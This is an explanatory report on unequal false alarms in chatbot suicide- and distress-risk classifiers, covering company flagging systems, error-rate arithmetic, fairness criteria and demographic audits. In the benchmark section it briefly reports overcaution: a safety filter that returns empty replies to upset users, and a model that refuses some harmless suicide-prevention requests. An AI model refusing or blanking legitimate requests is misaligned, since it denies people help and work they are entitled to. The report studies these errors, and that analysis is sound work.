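# Unequal false alarms in chatbot distress and suicide-risk classifiers, by gender, culture, neurotype and communication style

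## What do distress classifiers in chatbots detect, and what happens after a flag?

A distress classifier is a model that scores a message or conversation for signs of a mental-health crisis. Chatbot companies run these classifiers on ordinary chats and use the results to decide when to show a helpline, pass the chat to a different model or alert another person. The most familiar kind detects suicide risk, while others cover psychosis, mania or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. Any such classifier will sometimes flag people who are in no danger and miss people who are, and these errors may be more common for some groups than others. Men and women, speakers of different languages, or autistic and non-autistic people may describe the same state of mind in different words, and a classifier that fits one way of writing may misjudge another. There is little direct evidence on how often this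 happens in deployed chatbots, partly because companies publish little about their classifiers' errors.

### From message to flag

Suppose someone grumbling about work types "I can't do this any more". While the chatbot composes a reply, a second, much smaller model processes the text and returns a score, which is higher the more the text resembles the cases of distress its developers trained it to detect. If the score is above a threshold the company set beforehand, the system flags the conversation as needing some response. Otherwise, the chat continues. The sentence about work is hard to handle with any threshold, because an exhausted employee and a suicidal one could both write it.

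In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a classifier that scans active conversations on its consumer site, Claude.ai, for moments when "further resources could be beneficial". This is a broader test than whether the user is in danger. It covers possible suicidal thoughts and also fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. By that description, a flag on a novelist drafting a suicide scene is correct, but it would be a false alarm if it were read as a sign that the novelist is at risk.

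There is a case for having classifiers flag fiction. Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of leading models, and published the results in August 2026. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would still help with creative writing when the details suggested that the story was about the user's own death. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) that "models aren't great at detecting that." A classifier that ignored fiction would miss those users, though flagging all fiction would interrupt many writers.

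Anthropic has not published its threshold. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) describes adjusting thresholds for a different purpose, in classifiers that check ChatGPT's own replies and block those that break OpenAI's safety rules. Some harmful replies had got through because the classifier underestimated their severity. A company can move a threshold in this way whenever it comes to see one kind of mistake as worse than the other.

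Detection now also extends beyond single messages. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them in later conversations when a serious concern arises, so a request that seems harmless alone can be interpreted differently. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters because an inaccurate note about a person could affect how the system treats their next chat as well as the current one.

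### What OpenAI counts as distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the fullest public description of the categories. It covers three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on AI, which includes signs that someone has become attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. For each area, the company wrote a detailed guide, or taxonomy, that describes the features of such conversations and the replies it wants. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project.

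OpenAI also estimated how common each area is. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The estimate for messages was 0.05%, but it also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The estimates for emotional reliance were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Some users are counted in more than one area, so the percentages cannot be added to get a total.

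By September 2026, more than one billion people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the October 2025 rate of 0.15% still held, about 1.5 million of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

These are counts of what a detection system flagged, and nobody examined the users. False alarms raise the estimates and missed cases lower them. OpenAI warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve, and that even small differences in measurement matter a lot because these events are so rare. It does not state whether the system that produced the estimates also triggers responses in ChatGPT.

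### Counting the mistakes

Counting a classifier's mistakes requires a reference standard, which is a judgement of who really was at risk. It might be a clinician's rating of the conversation or the person's score on a questionnaire. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that the user is at risk in 100 of 10,000 conversations.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User at risk | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
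| User not at risk | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a flag on someone who is not at risk, and a false negative is a failure to flag someone who is. Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people not at risk who get a flag, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are true cases, here 80 of 278, or about 29%. The last two are easy to confuse, but the false positive rate matters to people who are well, while precision matters to reviewers working through flagged chats.

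If the classifier catches 90 of the 100 true cases at a lower threshold but also flags 495 of the others, recall rises to 90%, the false positive rate rises to 5%, and precision drops to about 15%. Every threshold involves this tradeoff, although a better classifier reduces it. OpenAI writes in a footnote, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones because so many more people are healthy.

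A classifier's error rate cannot be more certain than the labels that define its errors, and experts do not always agree on those labels. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular chatbot replies to people in distress were desirable, pairs of experts reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging replies, so agreement about who is at risk could be higher or lower.

### A banner, or a different model

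On Claude.ai, a flag produces a banner offering a chat with a trained person, a helpline to call, or resources for the user's country, drawn from a directory that the crisis-support organisation ThroughLine maintains for more than 170 countries. The banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude, according to Anthropic's help page *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*. The page now also lists a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, which the user can fill in on the non-profit Koko's website in about five minutes. Neither ThroughLine's helplines nor Koko receives anything from the conversation.

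Users can dismiss the banner if they find it irrelevant, and using or ignoring the resources does not affect their account. Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. That is a defensible choice for a banner, since a mistaken one takes a click to dismiss and perhaps causes some irritation.

A false positive can block the banner for a later true positive, because the banner does not reappear for about two hours after it is shown. If a short story triggers the banner at nine o'clock and the same user writes about real suicidal thoughts at ten, no second banner will appear, and the referral will depend on Claude's own reply. How often this happens is unknown.

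In ChatGPT, a flag can also change which model answers. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced in September that chats showing signs of acute distress would soon go to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary and applies message by message, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. The October account confirms that rerouting had gone ahead. Rerouting changes the conversation more than a banner does, but it is harder to notice. Someone flagged by mistake may notice only that the tone has shifted, with no explanation to accept or reject.

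### Bringing in another person

The most consequential flags reach a person. For adults using ChatGPT, this happens through Trusted Contact, an optional feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). In the settings, a user aged 18 or over (19 in South Korea) names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. Nothing further happens unless automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.

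If it does, ChatGPT first notifies the user that OpenAI may contact their trusted person, and suggests ways to start that conversation directly. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a brief message by email, text or app. The message gives only the general reason, without a transcript, and encourages the contact to check in. The sample wording on OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, includes a caution that the systems may not interpret every conversation perfectly.

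According to the same page, users who see no notice can assume that their chat has not gone to human review and that nobody will contact their trusted person. This means that people whose flags are later dismissed by reviewers still get the warning. Human review can spare them a message to their trusted person, but by then they have already learned that an automated system marked them as a possible suicide risk.

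Human review works as a second filter. If reviewers dismissed nine in ten of the 198 false positives in the invented table, but also wrongly dismissed one in ten of the 80 true cases, about 92 notices would go out, 72 of them justified. Precision would rise from 29% to about 78%, but recall would fall from 80% to 72%. Reviewers would never see the chats of the 20 people the classifier missed, so they cannot correct the imbalance if it misses one group more often than another. They might reduce an imbalance in false alarms, or add to it if they misread the same people the classifier does.

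The check also takes staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny team assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages could not keep up. It is unclear whether the reviewers of safety notices work under the same strain, but tired reviewers with long queues do a poor job of checking flags.

In September 2025, OpenAI launched a separate system for teenagers whose parents link accounts with them (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). The process began similarly, with automated detection and then trained reviewers, but ended with an alert to the parent if there were signs of acute distress. OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and judged this better than staying silent.

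ChatGPT's parental alerts now cover more situations. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers may alert a parent to a serious self-harm concern or to behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating. In *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, Moon (2026) reported in July 2026 a third trigger, the deactivation of a teenager's account over conversations about violence. Review may work differently for this third kind of alert. No alert includes the conversation.

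The two systems differ most in how much choice the user has. An adult picks the contact and can remove them at any time. Alerts for a linked teenage account are on by default and go to the linked parent. The teenager can end the alerts by unlinking the accounts, but the parent is then told. OpenAI describes no advance warning to the teenager like the one adults get. Alerts to parents may also be harder to trigger than parents would expect. In tests for Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026, only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered them.

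OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for privacy. A month later, it was working out when it might do so for a teenager in imminent danger whose parents it could not reach.

### Detecting distress is not the same as answering it well

Whether a system detects distress and whether the chatbot then responds well are separate questions, though press reports and company announcements often conflate them. A classifier may trigger a banner beside a poor reply, or it may flag nothing while the chatbot asks a gentle question and gives a helpline number. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) evaluated the two separately, testing three language models on more than 2,000 user inputs, first on how they sorted the inputs into six types of crisis and then on the quality of their replies.

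The clearest measure of the gap between recognising a crisis and responding well to it comes from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. They also listed what a good reply to each should do, such as recognise the crisis, calm the situation or name a suitable service. Three large language models then graded the replies of 25 leading models against these 6,901 criteria. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis but only 46.0% of those for de-escalating it.

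Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model met every recognition criterion, 36,337 in all over repeated runs. In 35.3% of them (15.9% for the best model), the reply still missed at least one step that the clinicians had asked for in connecting the user to help. In a sample of 200 such conversations, 94.5% offered some route to human help, but often a generic one where the clinician had wanted a specific service.

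In DistressBench, a safety filter caused one model, as its provider served it, to return an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The filter fired on 34.2% of the conversations in which the user was growing agitated and on 0.8% of those about planning a suicide, so it was responding to heated language much more than to danger. Every user in the benchmark is in crisis, so none of the empty replies was a false positive, and the benchmark cannot measure a false positive rate. But such a filter would presumably also flag people who are merely upset, and flag more of them where people express themselves more heatedly.

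The companies' own published scores also measure replies. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model of late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and to 86% of longer scenarios. It also reported that the model refused 0.075% of harmless requests on related topics, such as research into suicide prevention. That is a false positive rate for refusals, and it doesn't count how many of those harmless requests would have triggered the banner. OpenAI likewise scored the replies of a new version of its GPT-5 model at 91% compliance on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide.

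With access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Transluce compared the companies' consumer apps with the APIs through which developers use the same models. Apart from the resource banners, the apps were not generally safer. This suggests that the banner and the model are quite separate in practice. The app adds the banner, so a model's score, good or bad, doesn't indicate how accurately the banner appears.

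### What the companies do not publish

OpenAI has defined precision and recall and explained why it must accept some false positives, but it has not given its own precision, recall or false positive rate. Anthropic hasn't given these figures either. It says it prefers to err toward offering help that isn't needed, but not how often it does so. In their documents on these features, neither company gives the threshold, the reference standard behind it, or the number of Trusted Contact or parent alerts that reviewers approve and dismiss.

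The documents also contain no error rates by gender, culture, language or neurotype. For gender, at least, a rough breakdown looks feasible. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) splits growth in ChatGPT use by age, geography and gender, with gender inferred from whether users have typically feminine names. Splitting flags by inferred gender would show whether one group receives more of them, but not whether the extra flags were mistakes. Determining that would require a reference standard for a sample of flagged and unflagged chats from each group. A breakdown by neurotype would be harder because first names don't indicate whether someone is autistic, so a company would have to ask users.

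## When does a false positive rate count as unequal?

Even if a company published its error rates for every group, they would be hard to compare without some arithmetic, because true cases are so rare. Suppose that 1,500 of one million conversations, or 0.15%, come from someone at risk. That share matches OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning among weekly users, but OpenAI gives no figure per conversation, so it is only an illustration. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 and 9,985 of the other 998,500, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct.

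OpenAI's footnote on false positives uses a more extreme example, a rare disease. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, a test that found every patient and wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people would produce about 100 false alarms for each patient.

The invented classifier is also much more accurate than real models that predict suicide or self-harm. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of models that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, mostly from health records. Recall ranged from 45% to 82%, the false positive rate from 5% to 9% and precision from 6% to 17%. Dividing recall by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that someone is at risk. The invented classifier has a ratio of 90, while the pooled studies had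 ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculate in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that raising a 1% risk to 50% would take a ratio of 99, which they doubt any tool can reach.

Those models forecast future events from records. Recognising distress that someone has put into words is probably easier, so a chat classifier may well do better. If it did no better and had a ratio of 10, its precision in the million conversations would be about 1.5%.

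Precision also depends heavily on who takes the test. Spittal and colleagues applied one hypothetical model, with a likelihood ratio of 10, to several populations. Its precision was 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 17% for suicide among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in that same group. They also warn about studies that use equal numbers of cases and controls. On such a test set, the invented classifier would have a precision of 99%, compared with 12% in the million conversations. High precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore weak evidence of high precision in real use.

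### What could be equal

Two groups could be equal in several ways, each of which protects different people. In the table, P means probability, and a criterion is met when the quantity in the middle column is the same for both groups.

| Criterion | Quantity that must match | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | P(flag, given not at risk) = false positives ÷ everyone not at risk | People who are well, from unwarranted flags |
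| Equal recall | P(flag, given at risk) = true positives ÷ everyone at risk | People in danger, from going unnoticed |
| Equalised odds | Both of the above | Both |
| Equal precision | P(at risk, given flag) = true positives ÷ all flags | Reviewers, parents and contacts who act on a flag, and users whose flags they might otherwise discount |
| Calibration | P(at risk, given score *s*), for every score *s* | Anyone who relies on the score to mean the same thing for everybody |

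Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the name "equalised odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also rejected a simpler rule that requires a classifier to flag the same share of each group. If a larger share of one group is really at risk, even a perfect classifier would break that rule. A difference in how often two groups are flagged is therefore weak evidence of error.

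Much of the debate over these criteria grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was correct roughly as often for black defendants as for white defendants. ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared precision, and both sets of figures were correct.

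### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained the disagreement with one equation. Suppose a share *p* of a group's *N* conversations come from people at risk. The classifier produces *p* × recall × *N* true flags and (1 − *p*) × FPR × *N* false ones, where FPR is the false positive rate. The number of false flags per true flag is also (1 − precision) ÷ precision, so

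(1 − precision) / precision = [(1 − *p*) × FPR] / [*p* × recall]

and, after rearranging,

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall.

If a classifier has the same precision and recall for two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for those groups must differ. This follows from how the measures are defined, so it holds for any classifier. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision had to come with unequal error rates.

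Suppose group A is the population with the 0.15% base rate and group B has a base rate of 0.45%. Gaps like this are plausible, since autistic people, for instance, have a higher risk of suicide than the general population. If the classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate in both groups, it satisfies equalised odds. In a million conversations from group B, it produces 4,050 true flags and 9,955 false ones, so its precision is about 29%, compared with 12% for group A.

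To give group A the same 29% precision, the company would have to cut group A's false positive rate to about 0.33% while keeping recall at 90%, which takes a better classifier for that group. Raising group A's threshold would lower recall, and if recall fell to 70%, the classifier would miss 450 people at risk instead of 150. The company could instead match the groups by lowering group B's precision to 12%, but that means raising group B's false positive rate to about 3%, which adds 20,000 false flags and helps nobody in group A.

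Chouldechova's impossibility result follows from the equation. When base rates differ, a classifier with equal precision in both groups cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal recall. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) notes an exception for a classifier that separates the two classes perfectly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without using a threshold. They considered three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 20% of people with a score of 20% are positive cases. The average score among positive cases must be the same in both groups, as must the average score among negative cases. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can approximately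 meet them only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal.

Equal base rates don't guarantee fairness either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can meet every criterion on any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another. For example, a distress classifier with equal false positive rates at today's threshold may have unequal rates after the company changes it.

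### One calibrated score, two false positive rates

A classifier can score the same signs the same way for everyone and still have unequal false positive rates. Suppose it gives each conversation a risk score of either 10.05% or 0.05%. Both scores are accurate estimates of risk in each group, so the classifier is calibrated. The company flags every conversation with the higher score.

| Per million conversations | Group A | Group B |
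|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| True flags | 1,005 | 4,020 |
| False flags | 8,995 | 35,980 |
| Precision | 10% | 10% |
| Recall | 67% | 89% |
| False positive rate | 0.9% | 3.6% |

People in group B who are not at risk get four times as many false flags, even though the classifier has no separate rule for them. This happens because group B contains more people who show signs of danger, and most people who show those signs are not in danger. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes this effect for classifiers in general. At a fixed threshold, the false positive rate rises with a group's base rate, so a higher false positive rate can reflect either unequal treatment or a different population.

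A calibration check helps separate the two explanations. If a classifier misreads a group's slang as despair, people in that group will be at risk less often than others with the same score, and the check will fail. The classifier in the table passes, and its extra false flags come from a real difference in how common the warning signs are.

That does not make the difference harmless. Kleinberg and colleagues justify comparing error rates on the grounds that people in the higher-scoring group who are not positive cases have done nothing to deserve their higher scores. A well person in group B could fairly object to a 3.6% chance of a false flag, however good the explanation. Calibration alone is also a weak guarantee. A score that gave everyone their group's base rate would be calibrated but useless for finding individual cases.

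### Many conversations, one user

These rates describe a single conversation, but people use chatbots repeatedly. If each conversation has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, a user who is not at risk and has *n* conversations gets at least one false flag with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 4.9% for five conversations and 33% for forty. A group whose members use chatbots more often will therefore get more false flags per person, even if the rate per conversation is equal across groups.

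Small false positive rates add up quickly over repeated breast cancer screening. In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) studied nearly three million mammograms in the United States. About 8% of annual digital mammograms produced a false alarm, and the woman was called back for more tests. Over ten years of annual screening, an estimated 56% of women would have at least one false alarm.

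The risk of a false alarm in breast screening varies widely between women. Among those aged 40 to 49 who had annual tomosynthesis (three-dimensional mammography), the ten-year risk was 31% for women with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67% for women with extremely dense ones. Singh, Pitkäniemi and colleagues (2016), in *Cumulative risk of false positive test in relation to breast symptoms*, found a similar gap in Finland. After ten screens, 45% of women with a history of a lump had received a false alarm, against 17% of those without. The women with lumps also had more cancer (16% against 5%), so more false alarms came with a higher base rate. In a chatbot classifier, a habit of dramatic phrasing might cause repeated false flags without any such link to danger.

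An average false positive rate can hide errors that cluster in the same people. Suppose one user in ten has a false positive rate of 8.2% per conversation and everyone else has a rate of 0.2%, so the average is 1%. After forty conversations, 97% of the high-rate group have had at least one false flag, with more than three each on average, compared with 8% of the others. Across all users, 17% have had a false flag, compared with 33% if errors were independent and everyone had the same 1% rate. The clustered classifier looks better if we count how many people ever get a false flag, but it produces just as many false flags and 82% of them go to a tenth of its users.

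Clustering also makes repeated flags weaker evidence of risk. If errors were independent, a group A user flagged in two separate conversations would have about a 92% chance of being at risk, assuming that their true state is the same in both. For someone in the unlucky tenth, the chance would be only about 15%, because whatever triggered the first flag probably triggered the second. A company that treats repeated flags as confirmation would be most wrong about the users its classifier already tends to flag wrongly.

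### Who decides what the truth is

Every rate so far depends on the reference standard, and a different standard can turn the same flag from an error into a success.

In *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023) trained a model to identify adolescents who had already attempted suicide, using questionnaires that more than 10,000 Norwegian adolescents filled in during 1992. Two years later, the false positives, whom the model had wrongly flagged, reported a first attempt at three to seven times the rate of the adolescents it had correctly cleared. The ratio was higher when the threshold was stricter. This doesn't mean that most of the false positives attempted suicide, but some of the model's errors become correct predictions if the reference standard is an attempt at any time in the next two years.

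A reference standard that is wrong more often for one group than another can distort the comparison between them. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) examined this problem in the COMPAS data, which record arrests, not offences. If police are less likely to arrest white people for the same offence, some white defendants counted as law-abiding did reoffend. The gap in error rates was commonly attributed to different rates of reoffending. The researchers instead assumed that the true rates were equal and that the missing white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Under most assumptions about which defendants those were, the gap grew.

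*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that if labels are wrong equally often in every group, a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on those labels also has equal recall on the true labels. If the labels are less accurate for one group, the classifier can satisfy equalised odds on them and still be unfair.

The worst case for evaluating a distress classifier is probably when human raters make the same mistakes as the classifier. Suppose the classifier misreads dark humour in group A and flags 3% of the conversations from people who are well. Its true precision for the group is about 4%. If the raters misread half of the same jokes and make no other mistakes, the measured false positive rate falls to 1.5% and the measured precision rises to 52%, so group A appears to have the most reliable flags.

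Questionnaires raise a related difficulty. A questionnaire has what psychologists call measurement invariance if people with the same underlying severity are equally likely to give any particular set of answers, whichever group they belong to, so that P(answers, given severity and group) = P(answers, given severity). Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues explain in *Measurement Invariance* (2015) that researchers cannot validly compare average scores between groups without this property. They add that exact invariance rarely holds in practice, and that newer methods allow for small differences.

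Researchers test measurement invariance in stages. They check whether the same items belong together in both groups (configural invariance), whether each item is as strongly related to the underlying condition in one group as in the other (metric), and whether people with the same severity score the same on each item regardless of group (scalar). Some also compare the amount of measurement error in each group (residual).

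Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement Properties of the Suicidal Behaviour Questionnaire-Revised in Autistic Adults*, ran these tests on a four-item suicide questionnaire with 188 autistic adults and 183 adults from the general population. The questionnaire failed at the metric stage, mainly because of the items on telling others about suicidal intent and on the likelihood of a future attempt. Interviews with 15 of the autistic participants confirmed that they did not read those items as the designers intended. A classifier that used this questionnaire as its reference standard would inherit the problem, and nobody could detect it from the classifier's error rates alone.

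Shift workers might tick "trouble sleeping" on a depression questionnaire more often than equally depressed office workers, so some would pass the cut-off although they are fairly well. When real cases are rare, even a low rate of such errors in a reference standard can greatly reduce a classifier's measured recall. If the standard wrongly marked just 0.5% of the roughly one million people in group A who are not at risk, it would add about 5,000 false cases to the 1,500 real ones. The classifier would rightly leave nearly all of the 5,000 unflagged, and its measured recall would drop from 90% to about 22%.

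### When the flag offers help

In the COMPAS debate, a high score usually meant a penalty. Chouldechova restricts her analysis of harm to such cases and points out that some risk scores are meant to direct people to support, so a high score may benefit them. A distress classifier's flag can penalise or benefit the user, depending on what happens next.

*Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) repeats a rule from earlier work by Saleiro and colleagues that fairness checks should compare how often each group is missed when an intervention assists people, and compare false positives when it punishes them. By that rule, a classifier that triggers a helpline banner should have equal recall across groups. In the calibrated example above, group A therefore has grounds to complain, because the classifier misses a third of its people in danger, against about a tenth in group B, while the extra people falsely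 flagged in group B need little more than a click to dismiss the banner. If the flag instead sent an alert to a parent, group B would have grounds to complain, even though the classifier and its error rates were unchanged.

A stronger argument against equal false positive rates when the flag offers help is that equalising them can take help away. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) opposes the criterion as a measure of fairness in general. To bring group B down to group A's rate in the calibrated example, the company would have to ignore about three quarters of group B's high scores, chosen at random. Recall in group B would fall from 89% to 22%, and about 3,000 conversations with people in danger would lose the offer of help. Raising group A's rate instead would do little good, because flagging 27,000 more well people at random would catch only about 14 more true cases. The only good solution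 is a classifier that better distinguishes people in danger from people who are well.

The argument for equal false positive rates is that even well-meant flags can be a burden. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) makes this point about software that predicts which students are likely to struggle, so that advisers can support them. A false alarm can lead to an intervention the student didn't need, and the consequences of each error depend on what the staff do next. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes the principle behind equal error rates as giving people who behave the same way the same chance of a good or bad decision, whatever their group. That principle is strongest where a false flag changes which model answers, or tells a user that a stranger may read the chat.

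Equal precision matters mainly when a person has to act on the flag. If reviewers find that 29% of flags from group B are right but only 12% from group A, they may start to dismiss group A's flags too quickly, even the true ones. For automatic and inexpensive help, a gap of that size may not matter. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports an economic analysis of US primary care, which found that a safety plan and follow-up phone calls were cost-effective even if only 0.8% of flagged patients would go on to attempt suicide. The figure was 1.7% for cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more. Those estimates come from clinics and assume a false positive rate of 5%, but they suggest that low precision alone is a poor reason to withhold inexpensive help. Precision is also hard to keep equal because it depends on how users behave. If members of one group learn which phrases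 bring up the banner and stop using them, the precision for that group may change even though the classifier has not.

The argument for calibration is that it justifies using a single threshold for every group, so that people with the same estimated need get the same offer. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if scores are not calibrated, whoever acts on them has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. The objection is that estimated need may be a poor guide to real need in a group whose distress the classifier detects poorly.

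Some clinicians would rather not sort people by risk at all. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, cite a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They conclude that services should try to give every patient an adequate standard of care. Spittal and colleagues recommend a needs assessment and aftercare for everyone treated in hospital for self-harm. A chatbot could partly follow this advice by always showing every user a helpline link, which would remove any disparity in who sees it. But a company can't have people review every conversation or alert every user's relatives, so if it uses these measures, it still has to choose which errors to make equal.

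## What have audits found by gender, sexual orientation and race?

Nobody appears to have published an audit comparing how a working chatbot's distress classifier performs by gender, sexual orientation or race. The nearest evidence comes from models that process tweets, interview transcripts, descriptions of emergency patients and health records. Much of it concerns depression rather than immediate danger. The audits measure different things, and only a few give enough information to calculate a false positive rate.

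### Depression classifiers on Twitter

*Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) examined whether depression classifiers trained on social media work equally well across gender and racial groups. Researchers had by then been training such classifiers for most of a decade without checking this. The study used two existing collections of tweets. A user counted as depressed if they had publicly mentioned a diagnosis and reviewers judged the statement genuine. The smaller collection, CLPsych, had 475 depressed users and 475 controls. The larger, Multitask, had 1,400 of each and included part of CLPsych.

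Neither collection recorded anyone's race. The researchers inferred race and gender from the words in people's tweets, using classifiers that were about 82% accurate for race and 83% for gender, and kept only users for whom the classifier was more than 95% confident. That filter favours people whose writing fits the classifier's pattern for their group, which is a problem in a study of how language differs between groups. The depression models performed similarly when the researchers instead inferred the labels from users' names or from a separate set of each person's tweets.

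They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Because some groups were tiny, they merged Black, Asian and Hispanic users into one category, people of colour. In CLPsych, women of colour had an F1 of 0.41, against 0.77 for white women and 0.76 for men of colour. In Multitask, men of colour had the lowest F1 and women of colour had the highest.

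| F1 in Multitask | All users | Balanced to match US depression rates | Equal numbers from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers perform worse on people of colour in general, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.91 figure. The gap shifts from women to men between two overlapping datasets, probably partly because of small samples. CLPsych's training data contained no Hispanic men.

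A shortage of training data from people of colour cannot fully explain the gaps. The researchers trained models on equal numbers of users from each group in CLPsych, adding users in steps, and errors stayed higher for people of colour than for white users. They also rebalanced Multitask (see the table's last two columns). This raised the F1 for men of colour by only 0.03 and lowered it by 0.15 for both white men and white women, so the gap narrowed mostly because the classifier got worse for white users.

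F1 falls when a classifier misses true cases or raises false alarms, so either could explain these gaps. The paper's other fairness measures don't show which it was. One of them, "equal opportunity", had average gaps of 0.25 in CLPsych and 0.18 in Multitask. Aguirre and colleagues describe it as a comparison of false positive rates, but Hardt, Price and Srebro, who introduced the term, defined it as a comparison of recall.

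### A marker that depends on race

Part of the explanation may be that the signs of depression differ between groups. Earlier research found that depressed people use first-person words such as "I" and "my" more often. But Aguirre and colleagues found that in CLPsych, depressed people of colour used such words no more often than people of colour in the control group, and in Multitask the same was true of men of colour. Women also tended to use these words more than men, whether or not they were depressed. If a classifier treats frequent first-person words as evidence of depression, women without depression will start out closer to its threshold than men without depression.

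*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) found the same pattern for race. Its data were better suited to the question, because 868 Facebook users, half of them Black and half white, had shared their posts, stated their race and completed a depression questionnaire. Use of "I" rose with the severity of depression among white participants but not among Black participants. Models predicted severity from language fairly well for white people but poorly for Black people, even when trained only on Black people's posts. Together with the experiments on tweets, this suggests that collecting more text from an under-represented group may not be enough if the text lacks signals the model can use.

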